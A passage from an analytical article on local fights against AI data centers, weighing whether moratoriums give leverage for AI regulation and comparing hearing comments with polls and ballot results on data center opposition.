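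Taylor says local fights have also brought together voters of both parties who would otherwise have had little to do with AI policy. She expects this to give politicians an opening to propose AI regulation, a jobs guarantee and cleaner energy. She likes the idea of democratic governance of AI but says "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) likewise treats a moratorium as a way to force democratic control, not as the final goal.

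Blocking data centers gives opponents leverage over AI when they can trade permits for the rules they want. A county can offer to lift its ban, but no company can give it a law on AI in return. Congress could pass such a law but has no ban to lift. States are the only level of government that can both withhold permits and pass laws on AI, so Taylor's strategy has its best chance there. If Congress overrode state AI laws but spared state rules on data centers, as President Trump has proposed, control over permits would be one of the few powers states kept over AI companies.

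New York's pause is the nearest thing to a test, and nobody has yet used it to extract a rule about AI models.

### The wrong-target objection

Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, thinks the movement has the wrong target. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) presents her argument that a moratorium is a tempting shortcut that won't produce democratic oversight. She would regulate AI as a public utility. She also expects a moratorium to concentrate wealth further and push data centers into places with weaker protections. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a similar case, in which a project met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Unlike Buck, the institute concludes that the pause should be national.

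Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and his frequent co-author Nathan Sanders take a milder view in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They applaud the opposition but worry that it draws attention away from the power of AI companies. In the version on Schneier's website, *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), they ask states to regulate AI and propose a tax on AI computation.

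A council has authority over land, but most of what worries Americans about AI has little to do with land. Annenberg asked about 13 areas that AI might affect. Expectations were worst for privacy, children's safety online and jobs, and moving a data center to the next county helps with none of these. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. A council that refuses a permit can't target the uses people fear and spare a company's medical work.

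Better terms might also end the protests without changing AI. Masley mentions a survey in which 31% of people became more supportive of a data center after learning that it would reuse the same water for ten years. That figure leaves out anyone whose support fell, so the net effect is unknown.

Taylor replies that how much AI there should be is itself a political question. She objects to the assumption that everyone should have AI in schools, workplaces and personal life. For someone who wants less AI, refusing a data center is already an answer to that question. She also says the fights have changed the national conversation, which is plausible but hard to measure, since demand for regulation was high before the protests grew.

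Others doubt that better terms would satisfy people, because many residents don't believe the offers. The LessWrong post quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who kept hearing residents respond to promises about cooling, taxes and jobs with "I don't believe them." The post's author still opposes the movement, arguing that blocked chips would go to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. This distrust might prolong the protests, but it doesn't by itself lead to any particular rule for AI.

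A precedent from the 1960s is more encouraging for Taylor's side. In 1965 advisers to the federal government proposed a National Data Center that would combine records held by different agencies. Arthur Miller, a legal scholar quoted in the LessWrong post, called the proposal a "lightning rod" for discontent with computers. The government dropped the plan after hostile hearings in Congress, and the debate contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974, which still limits how federal agencies use personal records.

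In that case the government was proposing what people feared, and Congress controlled both the center and the records. A legislator who disliked the center could write a law about the records in the same committee. Opponents of a data center in Birmingham have to persuade one set of officials about the building and a different set about AI.

### Who takes part

People who speak at public hearings are a poor sample of the public. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer matched speakers at planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns with voter records. The speakers tended to be older than other voters and were more likely to be men, homeowners and longtime residents. About 15% spoke in favor of new housing, and more than 60% opposed it.

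Data center hearings probably attract similar people, but they seem to misrepresent public opinion less. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local meetings were negative. The table compares that share with the polls and the November votes, counting only people who took a side.

| Measure | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
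|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF poll, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Gallup poll, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Heatmap poll, May | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Local ballot questions, November (median) | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Annenberg survey, June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Comments at local meetings | 90% | not reported | about 90% |

Speakers at data center hearings exaggerate the public's view, while speakers at housing hearings can contradict it. In the ITIF poll, Americans favored new housing in their community by 58% to 15%. The two housing figures come from different places and years, but the gap between them is very large. A council that follows the speakers at a data center hearing is therefore more likely to be doing what most residents want than one that follows the speakers at a housing hearing.

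Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income, so the people who do attend may share their neighbors' view even if they don't resemble them. But educated and well-connected neighborhoods blocked freeways more often than poor and Black ones did, and data center campaigns also need time, lawyers and access to officials.

Residents' influence also depends heavily on state law, whatever they think about AI. A Caltech survey found similar support for data center bans in Texas and Michigan, but Michigan had twelve county bans and Texas, where counties have few powers, had one.

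Most people affected by AI never get a hearing. According to Fortune, only 8% of opponents live near a data center. An office worker in Chicago who fears losing a job to AI has no vote on a rezoning in rural Georgia. Residents who do have a vote must usually argue about water, noise and traffic, because those are the grounds on which a council can lawfully refuse. Their views on AI may affect how they feel about the building, but rarely become part of the official reasons for the decision.
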